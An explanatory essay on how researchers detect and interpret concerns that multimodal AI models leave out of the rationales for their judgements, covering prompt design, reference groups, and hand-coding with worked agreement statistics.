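# Concerns that AI models leave out when they explain their judgements

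## How models and people are asked to judge and give reasons

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and, increasingly, make judgements about pictures, such as whether a street looks safe, a photograph is genuine, or a household robot is about to hurt someone. The model can also give reasons for its judgement. An omission occurs when, across many cases, those reasons leave out a concern that people stress when judging the same cases. Whether an answer mentions a concern depends partly on how the question was asked, so it helps to know how researchers question both models and people.

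### Models, prompts and judgement tasks

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical family of multimodal models. All of them accept text and images, and some also accept audio. The user supplies a prompt, which consists of the instructions, any background information and the pictures. The model then writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so a reason written before a verdict can influence the verdict.

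A judgement task is a prompt for a verdict, such as a rating or a choice. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had two models rate short Instagram videos on 17 scales from 1 to 7, covering how arousing, dramatic and novel a given viewer would find them. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two models compare pairs of images of the same Seoul street, for instance one with a delivery robot and one without, and pick the image that looked safer, with no ties allowed.

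Models are also asked to judge actions. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests how well they can tell from video frames whether a household robot's action is safe or dangerous. In *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), the model instead sees a home from the robot's point of view and picks what the robot should do next. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up before someone slips, or it can try to comfort her.

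Suppose an image shows a robot carrying a hot pan through a kitchen where a child is playing. Most people who rate the robot's action mention the risk of burns. The model's rationale (the free-text reasons given with a judgement) describes the action as helpful and tidy but doesn't mention the child. The people and the model could still give the same rating, say 4 out of 5. A person might find the risk tolerable because the pan has to leave the stove somehow and the robot is keeping well clear of the child. Anyone who compared only the ratings would record perfect agreement and miss the difference in reasons.

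Ratings from models can also be uninformative because most of them are high. When Han and colleagues tried using a model to check the quality of their own material on a five-point scale, it gave 4 or more in over 85% of cases, so they switched to yes-or-no questions.

The kitchen example does not predict what models usually do. When Han and colleagues had ten models choose between actions, the models tended to favour safety and neglect privacy. But picking the safe action from a list that contains it is easier than raising a danger unprompted. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, offers a closer parallel to the kitchen example. In about half of the episodes where model-based agents caused harm, the agents never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

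### Who collects rationales, and why

Some researchers would like models to stand in for survey respondents. Studies with human participants are slow and laborious, and they need care when vulnerable people take part. Shrestha and colleagues hope that simulated participants could help researchers find a study's weak points before any real person takes part. But in their own study, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, each model scored only 0.14 against the matching human participants, who scored 0.29 against one another. The models' written reasoning helped the researchers work out why. It mostly described the videos coherently, so gross misunderstanding of the pictures is unlikely to explain the gap.

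Developers collect rationales from model judges, models that grade or check the output of people or other models. In the usual setup, as described in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives one item, a pair or a list, along with the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, ranking or label, and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Developers like this because it costs less than human graders and scales far better. Chehbouni and colleagues think developers are more enthusiastic than the evidence justifies, because it has not been adequately shown that these judges measure what they are supposed to measure.

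Developers also train models on a judge's verdicts, so those models can learn to overlook the same concerns as the judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes as standard a set-up in which the judge marks whether an answer meets each of several weighted criteria, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. An answer that overlooks burns loses no reward if none of the criteria mention them.

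People who study the design of robots and streets have a more practical use for reasons. A designer might learn from a tally of choices that pedestrians prefer the pavement without the robot, but not what to change. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the models' rationales treated the delivery robot mainly as an obstacle, and the humanoid as either a threat or a protector. Making a robot narrower might make it less of an obstacle but would do little to make it less threatening.

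### Answering as a described person

Many of these studies use a persona prompt, in which the model answers as a described person. Jang and colleagues gave each model 500 synthetic personas. Each persona's card listed gender, age, occupation, income level and place of residence, followed by a short introduction and a few lines on household finances. One card described a 25-year-old job seeker in Incheon on a low income. They asked the model to judge the street as each persona would. Each model made 18 comparisons per persona, giving about 9,000 answers.

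Giving a model a persona changes the reasons it gives for a judgement, including the concerns it raises, more than it changes its description of what it sees. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) had two models rate, caption and tag 50 city scenes and write a justification for each, under 24 profiles that combined gender, economic status, politics and personality. Captions written under different profiles were only 2.3 to 3.7% less alike than captions written under the same profile. For justifications the difference was 14.9 to 30.0%, and economic status had the largest effect.

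The answers don't necessarily resemble those of real people who fit the card. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by shuffling their participants' profiles, so the model answered as the wrong person. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the human ratings dropped from 0.14 to 0.02, which suggests it had been using the profiles. Qwen 3 Omni's dropped only from 0.14 to 0.12, so the profile had hardly mattered. Jang and colleagues treat their personas as something to vary in an experiment rather than as a substitute for a population.

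In a search for omissions, the card counts as part of the question. If the model in the kitchen example is given a card describing a mother of two toddlers, its rationale may well mention burns, but a reader would learn as much about the card as about the model from that mention.

### Reason first or verdict first

Jang and colleagues had the models write the reason before the choice. They also switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out reasoning before it responds. With the mode on, a concern can appear in that reasoning but not in the stated reason, or the reverse. Researchers also can't always get a model to give its verdict before any reasoning. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that models built to reason will do so before answering, whatever format the prompt specifies.

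Whether a judge gives its critique before or after its verdict can affect the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave a critique then a verdict, a verdict then a critique, or a verdict alone when assessing written answers to medical and scientific questions. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Compared with critique-first, it made the critique fit the verdict better in seven of the eight and pushed the judges towards more favourable verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge that starts with a mistaken critique may be anchored to it. Their judges were two fairly small models working on text alone, so the result may not carry over to large models working with pictures. Even a critique that fits its verdict may be unfaithful, meaning that it fails to name what influenced the verdict.

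Asking judges for a verdict without reasons has mixed effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that this made judges less consistent. For example, a judge might score one answer higher when rating each separately, then choose the other when comparing the two. Zhang and colleagues asked the identical question several times and found that verdicts without reasons were the most repeatable. These are different kinds of consistency, and a judge can have one without the other.

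Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of extracting survey answers from models, using four surveys of political attitudes and 32 million simulated responses. On three of the four surveys, the method that best matched individual people's answers had the model choose from the permitted options without giving a rationale. A researcher who cares only about matching answers has good reason to use this method, but won't learn from it which concerns the model left unmentioned.

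In the kitchen example, a model that writes "helpful and tidy" before choosing a rating has already given reasons for a high one. If it writes "4" first, it then has to justify the 4, and mentioning the risk of burns would not help.

### One reason or all of them

In its prompt, *Robots in the City* asked for one or two sentences giving the main reason the chosen image looked safer. That is sensible if the aim is to learn what mattered most, but it leaves out lesser concerns. A model could notice the danger to the child, rank it below tidiness and not mention it, while still following the instructions.

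The request also called for points in favour of the chosen image and had no natural place for points against it. This may partly explain why Gemma 4's rationales mostly described the humanoid robot as threatening when the model preferred the empty street, but almost entirely as protective when it chose the same humanoid. The model could have had both thoughts each time and, in response to this request, given only the one that supported its choice.

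Asking for every consideration would catch more concerns, but it would probably also bring in some that didn't affect the verdict, because a long list is easy to write.

Instructions can also steer the content of an explanation more directly. Jang and colleagues told the models to think about the robot's job, its size and shape, and its position. Nothing in that list prompted a model to mention cameras or privacy, though it could still have done so. One of the prompts in *HomeSafe-Bench* is more restrictive. The part labelled as reasoning requires only a brief description of what the robot is doing, and if the action is safe, the verdict must be the single word "Safe". In the kitchen example, a model could follow that format exactly and never explain why the child's presence was acceptable.

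### Free text or a fixed list

Pollsters have long known that offering a list of answers changes which ones people give. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard five options, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. The share who named an issue outside those five was 8% with the list and 43% without it. In the kitchen scene, both the people and the model will probably give "safety" as a reason more often if they can tick it on a list than if they have to write it themselves, and they may not give it at all if the list omits it.

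Fixed categories also leave out some of people's concerns in studies of images. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images and mark fixed categories such as bias, violence and sexual content. People could also leave comments, where they mentioned fear, disgust and, in one case, a child hanging off a rail who might fall. None of the main categories covered a possible accident, which is the concern at issue in the kitchen.

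Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used both formats. They asked 136 people and four multimodal models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, pick one to three reasons from a list of ten, and explain their judgements in free text. People's explanations sometimes drew on everyday experience, such as having seen the same damage when doing laundry. The list included intuition but not experience. A participant who recognised the damage and judged the photo real would have had to pick something like "looks like a real photo", and that reason alone would not have shown that they had seen such damage before.

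People often skip free-text explanations. In Tan and colleagues' study, participants wrote something in 57.9% of trials, while the models, which were instructed to give an explanation, did so in all but one of 5,600. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 16.8% of ratings came with a comment. A third of the participants never left one, and 90 people left more than 20 each, so a minority supplied much of the material.

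The difference between how models and people were asked for reasons is largest in the study by Jang and colleagues. The models gave a reason for every choice, while the 25 human respondents could write one optional remark after all 18 choices, and 15 did. By then, they could easily have forgotten a worry about a particular street. Comparing those 15 remarks with thousands of model rationales can show that people raised a concern the models did not. It is much weaker evidence that people overlooked a concern the models raised, because a person who wrote nothing about collisions may have thought of them on every street.

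## What counts as an omission and when it is a fault

Every rationale leaves most things out. Someone who rates the robot in the kitchen doesn't mention the colour of the tiles, and nobody minds. To pick out the silences worth studying, a researcher needs a reference group, meaning the people whose judgements and reasons the researcher compares with the model's. A model then omits a concern when four conditions hold:

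1. The model and the reference group judged the same cases.
2. The reference group stresses the concern.
3. The model's rationales do not mention it.
4. The pattern holds across many of the cases.

Suppose researchers take 50 pictures of a robot carrying a hot pan past a child, and ask 20 people and a model to rate each one and give reasons. The people mention burns in 70% of their rationales, and the model mentions them in 4%. This is an omission even if the ratings are identical. It would not be one if the child had been cropped out of the model's copies of the pictures, or if only one of the 20 people had mentioned burns. With a single picture, the model could have left out burns by chance, because it may write a different rationale the next time.

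There is no set percentage at which a concern counts as one that people "stress". Researchers have to choose a threshold, and they should do so before they read the model's rationales. Otherwise they could pick whichever threshold produces an omission.

They also need to compare rationales case by case, because people and a model can have the same mention rate (the share of rationales that mention a concern at least once) but mention the concern in entirely different cases. If half the pictures show a child near the pan and half show an adult, people might mention burns only for the child and the model only for the adult. Both would have a mention rate of 50%, but the model would have left out the risk to the child every time.

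The definition relies on the reasons people are willing to put in writing, which may not include everything that sways them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. Some versions of the file described a remorseful defendant and others an unrepentant one. The judges upheld the unrepentant man's conviction more often, yet none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o didn't mention it either, but the definition doesn't count this as an omission because the judges left it out too.

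### Things that look like omissions

A rationale can also go wrong by describing something that isn't there. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied models that label memes as harmful or harmless and explain the label. They tested eight methods of producing rationales, with five models and four collections of memes. To calculate a visual evidence score, they split each rationale into small claims about the picture (who is in it, what they look like, how they relate to one another) and measured the share that the image supports. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 across the four collections when it simply reasoned in text, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of its claims about the picture had no support. A larger model from the same family scored 69 to 81.

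Their other measure, the safety attribution score, applies only to rationales whose visual claims all passed. It covers three errors: inventing a harm in a harmless meme, passing a harmful meme without naming any harm, and labelling a harmful meme correctly but for the wrong reason, such as the wrong target. The score is

1 − (invented harm + missed harm + wrong reason) / 3,

where each term is an error rate. The small model scored 73 to 81 on this and the larger one 81 to 89. Better labels did not guarantee better reasons. One method that lets the model manipulate the image as it reasons raised the small model's accuracy on one collection from 60.2% to 74.6%, while its attribution score fell from 72.7 to 65.3.

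Neither score would detect the omission in the kitchen example. A rationale whose only claim about the picture is that the robot is holding a pan gets full marks for visual evidence, even if it never mentions the child. The missed-harm error comes closer, but it is counted only when the model also gets the label wrong, so it would not apply to a model that rates the robot exactly as people do but never mentions burns.

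Giving a fact weak emphasis is different from leaving it out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model set-ups on 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each set-up summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. The largest shift towards favourable facts was 0.031, on a scale where one dropped fact counts for 0.333. The goal changed the wording much more, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

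A model that puts burns last and calls them a slight risk has therefore not omitted them, though it may mislead a reader about as badly as if it had. Omissions were rare in *JANUS*, but the models there were given all six facts in writing, so the result gives little reason to expect omissions to be rare in the kitchen example.

A rationale may say only "the child is close". Most readers would understand that as a worry about burns, but it could also be a plain description of the scene. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a strict rule for a similar problem. Its 1,200 images, a quarter of them of homes, contain hazards that are easy to overlook. An answer passes only if it names the hazard and explains why it is dangerous, so "the child is close" would fail. On the home images, with no extra help, OpenAI's o3 passed 57% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash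 47% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 25%.

A strict rule like this makes results easier to reproduce, but it treats a model that detected the danger and described it only briefly like one that detected nothing. The rule also has to apply to people's notes, since someone who wrote "kid right there!" would fail it too. A researcher who read those notes generously and the model's strictly would report an omission that came only from the uneven scoring.

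Finally, a model may leave out a concern because it reached a different verdict. If people call the robot's action unacceptable because of the child and the model calls it acceptable, the omission may reflect that disagreement, since people who defend opposite verdicts usually give different reasons. A wrong verdict also does not mean that the model missed the danger. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), models that judged an unsafe image safe had usually answered a question about the hazard correctly. Omissions are easiest to interpret when the model and people reach the same verdict.

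### When the question shapes the reasons

Some prompts, like Jang and colleagues', ask for one main reason. A model that always ranks burns second then has a mention rate of 0% for burns. If people answered the same question and most of them named burns, there is a real difference in which reason comes first. A report could fairly say that the model never gives burns as its main reason, but not that it overlooks burns. If the people could list every reason while the model could give only one, the comparison can't show even a difference in main reasons.

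The opposite problem arises when the prompt names the concern. A model told to consider safety, usefulness and cost will probably mention safety, which shows little more than that it read the instructions. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, model judges wrote reasons structured around a five-part rubric, while the people comparing the same replies never saw the rubric. If the models raised one of its five themes more often than the people did, the rubric alone might explain the difference. An omission is more informative in this situation, because a model that says nothing about the child has done so just after reading the word "safety".

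Prompting a model to consider a concern can lead it to mention the concern with little effect on its rulings. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its rationales then often acknowledged the defendant's efforts at reconciliation after the war but dismissed them as irrelevant to guilt, and its rulings still showed no significant effect of sympathy. I think the definition is right not to count this as an omission, because a reader can see that the concern came up and how the model treated it, and can disagree.

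The third difficulty arises when a task is entirely about safety. If the question is whether a robot's action is safe, every rationale mentions safety, so a researcher who counts only mentions of safety finds perfect agreement. But a rationale can still omit particular kinds of danger. For example, a model might write that the floor is dry and the robot has a firm grip, which covers slips and spills but not burns.

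Wang and colleagues found something similar in the comments of people rating AI-generated images for harm. Raters often mentioned nudity instead of stereotypes or violence, perhaps because nudity is easier to recognise with confidence. The researchers suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label, so that raters can also record the less striking concern.

Categories can also be too fine. If "burns" is split into burns from the pan, the oil and the handle, almost everyone will omit something. A sensible level of detail separates people's reasons only where they would lead to different actions. Burns and slips require different precautions, but burns from the pan and burns from its handle mostly don't.

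### From omission to fault

So far an omission is only a difference between two sets of rationales. Calling it a fault takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People stress the concern.
2. The concern bears on the case.
3. A reader would take the rationale to give the reasons that matter.
4. The rationale leaves this one out.

If all of that is true, the rationale misleads its reader about what matters in the case. A rating of 4 for the robot may still be sensible, and the model may have considered the child without saying so.

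The easiest of the four premises to check is that the rationale leaves the concern out, provided there is a rule for whether remarks like "the child is close" count as mentioning the concern. Reading the whole answer still helps, because a description above the rationale may already have warned that the child is within reach of the pan.

### Which people stress it

In the war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran counted how often rationales discussed policy, meaning the ruling's effect on future behaviour. GPT-4o never discussed it, while 63% of the students and only 16% of the judges did. The students also wrote the longest answers, but adjusting for length did not change the pattern. The same GPT-4o rationales therefore have a glaring omission compared with the students' and a slight one at most compared with the judges'.

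The choice of human raters can matter even more for scores. SummEval is a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a model rate the same summaries. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

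A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were applying some shared standard rather than rating carelessly. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model's ratings did. Making the model 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its agreement with the crowd near zero.

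There is some reason to prefer the experts. Such ratings are normally meant to distinguish between the systems that wrote the summaries, and the experts' ratings did, while the crowd's varied with the article and hardly at all with the system. But Narayanan doesn't say which panel was right. The panels also worked under different conditions, since the experts could see one another's scores before a second round. And because the study didn't compare the raters' reasons, it can't show that the two panels had different concerns. It does show that high agreement within a group doesn't prove that it is the right group to compare a model with.

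In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate about 1,000 AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4. Women gave an average score of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters gave an average of 1.20 and White raters 0.77. These differences are modest. For example, a woman's score would be higher than a man's about 55% of the time.

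The gap between these raters and trained safety experts was more striking. For a quarter of the images, most of the experts judged the image safe but the wider panel judged it unsafe, and the two groups disagreed most about bias. If a model never mentioned stereotypes, its explanations might seem adequate when compared with the experts' judgements but negligent when compared with the panel's. However, Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that the experts found contentious, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary images.

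They have much less evidence about reasons. Only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment, and they had a model summarise the comments of three groups of women instead of coding them by hand. All three groups raised similar themes, but white women mentioned a broader range of stereotypes, including ones about nationalities and about jobs such as secretary. This is weak evidence that different groups have different concerns.

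In the position paper *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) argues that researchers should stop reducing such differences to one correct answer. Twelve people from seven Montreal community organisations described 100 street scenes under 30 headings by choosing from fixed labels, and seven models did the same. The models tended to agree with people more under the headings where people agreed with one another. Where people disagree, a model's poor score may therefore partly reflect the lack of a settled human view to match.

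The usual way of combining raters' answers can also erase a concern before the model is compared with people. Where raters could tick several labels, Mushkani kept those that at least half of a scene's raters had chosen, and no scene had more than three raters. If one of three raters uses a wheelchair and is the only one to tick a label about access, the label disappears, and a model that never mentions access then counts as agreeing with the raters.

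Declining to answer needs equally careful interpretation. When asked for an overall impression of a street, several models chose "Not applicable" more often than people did, and "Accessible" less often. This may not reflect neglect of accessibility, because the models were told to use "Not applicable" when unsure, while the people had a separate option, "Cannot judge". Mushkani wants benchmarks to report refusals and disagreement openly, and to let affected communities challenge the categories. Labels from twelve people can't establish what Montreal cares about, and Mushkani doesn't claim they can, but the argument about method doesn't depend on sample size.

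No group is the natural choice for every task, so researchers need a reason for choosing one, such as that its members know the danger or will live with the result. If any group were acceptable, the premise that people stress the concern would be worthless, because every model omits something that somebody cares about. For the kitchen robot, parents of small children and burns nurses would both be good choices. The finding should name the group, because another researcher can check the claim "parents mention burns and this model doesn't" but not "the model ignores human concerns".

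### Whether the concern bears on the case

People can stress things that don't matter, so when Giannouris and colleagues chose the facts for their scenarios, they kept only those that could plausibly affect the person's decision. The child's presence easily meets this test, because even someone who finds the robot's action acceptable would probably change their mind if the child were one step closer to the pan.

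In other cases it is harder to say whether an omission is a fault. Wang and colleagues found that people often treated distorted faces and other glitches as part of an image's harm, and one person took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Developers normally treat glitches as a quality issue, and a model that judged harm without mentioning them would be following that convention. Wang and colleagues think the convention misses something, because a grotesque face can upset a viewer whatever caused it. Counting how many people mentioned glitches won't settle who is right.

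The same goes for the court case. A formalist, who thinks judges should stick to statute and precedent, would say GPT-4o was right to leave policy out. A legal realist, who thinks judges do and sometimes should look further, could call the omission a serious gap. Sympathy seems a clearer case, because the designers of the original experiment chose it as a legally irrelevant factor. Yet Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime. So whether an omission is a fault can depend on a dispute about the subject itself, which more rationales won't resolve.

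### What a reader takes the rationale to offer

Leaving reasons out is often allowed, and sometimes it is good practice. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, requires lenders who turn someone down to disclose the principal reasons, and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The applicant therefore can't assume that the lender has listed every reason. A model asked for its main reason can similarly defend leaving out the others.

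The defence is weaker when somebody is going to act on the reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the US. Their assets are over the limit, and they also own a home they could live in. Either fact rules them out. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, attributed the denial to the assets and cited the correct regulation. That explanation is true, but if the family bring their assets under the limit and apply again, they will be denied again because of the home.

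Each independent ground for denial can be treated as a set of facts, here {assets} and {home}. An explanation shows how to overcome the denial only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every set. Citing only the assets fails because it leaves out {home}. If two grounds had a fact in common, citing that one fact could be enough. Arunkumar worked this out for seven rule systems, including those for food assistance and student aid. In six of them, no single ground was worth citing alone in at least 95% of denials with two or more grounds.

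Arunkumar then collected explanations from 20 models. Of the 17,859 that gave at least one ground completely and correctly, 37% still left the applicant with no way to reverse the decision. Asking model judges whether the reasons were correct did not expose the problem, because they gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to between 84% and 89% of explanations, whether or not they would help. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge could tell useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly.

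The standard prompt may partly explain the omissions, because it asked for only two to four sentences for an audit log. When the prompt asked for every rule behind the denial, the share of explanations that offered a way out of the denial rose by between 14 and 61 percentage points among the 14 open models with the most room to improve. But a few sentences were usually enough, since the strongest commercial models offered a way out in 92% to 99% of cases under the standard prompt. Their average fell to 84% when there were four or more grounds for denial.

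There is no rulebook for the kitchen case from which to calculate the missing grounds, so a reference group has to be used instead. The risk to the reader is much the same. Suppose a model rates the robot's action unacceptable because the pan might drip, but its rationale omits the child. A designer who trusts that rationale adds a lid, and the robot still carries a hot pan past a child.

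## How rationales are coded by hand

Coding a text means labelling it according to written rules. To find out whether a model omits burns, researchers have coders read each rationale and mark whether it mentions them, then compare the counts for the model with those for the reference group. Social scientists call this method content analysis. They also use thematic analysis, which looks for patterns of meaning and often involves no counting. Thematic analysis can help researchers decide what to count, but showing that a model omits a concern requires content analysis, because researchers need to know how often the concern comes up.

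### Choosing rationales and hiding who wrote them

The sample needs human and model rationales for the same cases, in similar numbers for each case. If researchers draw 200 human rationales at random and most concern a few dramatic pictures, people will seem more worried about burns than they are.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat ratings without comments. Suppose 100 people rate a picture, 17 leave a comment, and 12 of those mention burns. The mention rate is 71% of comments but only 12% of ratings. The higher figure leaves out everyone who didn't comment, while the lower one assumes they weren't concerned about burns. Neither can be fairly compared with the rate for a model that had to give a reason every time. It is better to require a reason from everyone, but if the ratings have already been collected, researchers should report both figures.

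Coders shouldn't know who wrote a rationale, or they may read a vague remark like "the child is close" more generously when it comes from a person. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found that when assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and had to make a subjective yes-or-no judgement, the odds ratio (a standard measure of a treatment's effect) was about 36% lower, which favoured the treatment. Analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes showed almost no difference. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), also found that unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits, though with low certainty. The size of the bias is likely to differ in studies of rationales, but deciding whether a vague remark expresses a worry is also a subjective judgement.

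Removing the author's name is not enough to hide whether a person or a model wrote a rationale, because models tend to write polished sentences and people write things like "kid right there!". Researchers can also correct the spelling, strip out formatting and phrases such as "as an AI", and shuffle the two sets together. Rewriting everything in one style would hide more, but the rewriter may turn a vague remark into a clear one. A simple check is to ask coders, once they have finished, to guess who wrote each rationale. If they are right 90% of the time, the blinding has mostly failed and readers should know that.

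### Splitting the text into units

Coders need to know which stretch of text each label applies to. Geisler and Swarts (2019), in *Segmenting the Data*, a chapter of their textbook on coding language, recommend splitting all of the text before coding any of it, using a rule that requires little judgement. Coders then make one decision at a time and can't disagree about where a passage begins. One researcher in the chapter first defined a joke as a set of comments organised around a single target, which took a lot of interpretation, and later switched to comments that made the audience laugh.

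A common unit is the t-unit, a main clause plus everything that depends on it. The rationale "The robot is being helpful, but the child could get burned because the pan is within reach" splits into two t-units at "but", one about helpfulness and one about burns. If coders split it at every clause, they would also have to label "because the pan is within reach" by itself, and they might disagree on what it is about. If they left the sentence whole and could give it only one label, they would have to choose between helpfulness and burns. Human notes need an extra rule because many are fragments with no verb.

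Researchers who only want a mention rate can treat each rationale as one unit and have coders mark every concern they find in it. Splitting rationales into smaller units matters more when researchers want to know how much of the text is about each concern. As Geisler and Swarts point out, "20% of the units" means very little when the units range from a sentence to two pages.

### Building the codebook

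Coders sort the rationales using a codebook, which is a written list of categories with rules and examples. The categories can come from the texts, from theory or from both, and this choice can determine whether the coders detect an omission.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) drew their categories from model responses alone in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. They then read about 100 responses and drew up 16 categories of reason, such as saving the most lives, saving the vulnerable and appealing to the law. This suited their aim of describing how models reason.

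Suppose, though, that someone used the same list to compare models with people, and that many people said the car shouldn't swerve because steering into someone is worse than failing to steer away. None of the 16 categories covers that reason. Coders would have to ignore it or put it under "other" or in a category where it doesn't belong. The table would have no row for swerving, so readers couldn't tell that the models had left that reason out.

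Every category in any codebook built from model texts is there because some model gave that reason. Researchers can use such a codebook to find that models mention a concern less often than people do, but it has no category for a concern that never came up in those texts. A codebook built only from human texts has no category for concerns that only models raise.

Researchers can draw a list of reasons from theory, so that it doesn't depend on the answers people or models give. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios. For some of these, both groups chose their reasons from ten principles adapted from philosophers' lists of basic duties, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. A list like this lets a study show that one or both groups neglect a principle. It also meant that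 nobody had to interpret free text, although offering people a list can prompt reasons they wouldn't have thought of.

But theories have gaps too. For *Faculty adoption of AI-assisted teaching tools in Chinese higher education* (2026), two researchers interviewed university teachers and started with 22 codes drawn from theories of why people adopt technology. After coding five interviews, they had to add three codes, including one for teachers who used the tools to comply with expectations without being convinced of their value.

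A sensible approach is to start with a list from theory, read a pilot sample with equal numbers of human and model rationales, add whatever is missing, and finalize the list before the main count. It matters who reads the pilot sample. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists and a model developer labelled the faults in a model's answers to questions about scientific papers. Of their 49 labels, 20 came from both, 14 only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists, so almost a third would have been missing without the scientists. In the kitchen example, it would be wise to have a parent on the team.

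Each category then needs a definition and examples. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (2025) calls for clear cases, marginal cases and non-cases. An entry for burns might look like this:

- **Definition:** the rationale presents contact with something hot as a possible harm to someone.
- **Clear case:** "The child could touch the pan."
- **Marginal case:** "The child is too close to that pan." Count it, because "too close" expresses a worry and the pan is the obvious reason.
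- **Non-case:** "The child is close to the pan." Don't count it, because it may only describe the scene.

Coders will still argue about "kid right there!", and whatever they decide should go into the entry.

### Coding separately and measuring agreement

Coders practise on a few rationales, and then at least two of them code the same material without consulting each other. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, advises researchers to decide in advance how much agreement they will accept. Guidance that Halpin cites suggests a maximum of 30 to 40 categories in one sitting, because coders can keep only so many in mind. Halpin also recommends that someone other than the coders merge the results and calculate agreement, and do so again after every quarter of the material, because coders' habits drift.

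The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which two coders agree. But coders who rarely use a category will agree most of the time even if they apply it at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 100 rationales and mark those that mention safety:

| | B marks safety | B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks safety** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **A doesn't** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
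| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 70 = 90 rationales, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder marks safety a quarter of the time. If they did so independently of each other, both would mark it in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of cases and neither would in 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so chance agreement is 0.625. Then

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73.

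A kappa of 0.73 means the coders achieved 73% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

A common alternative is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two coders, and in this example it also comes to 0.73. Geisler and Swarts (2019) note in *Achieving Reliability* that the two measures are often close but can diverge when coders lean towards different categories.

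Whether 0.73 is good enough depends on the standard used. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) describes the two usual ones. Krippendorff customarily requires at least 0.8 and accepts values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. A much-cited scale by Landis and Koch calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they described their own cut-offs as "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's limits seem safer for anyone who intends to claim that a model neglects something.

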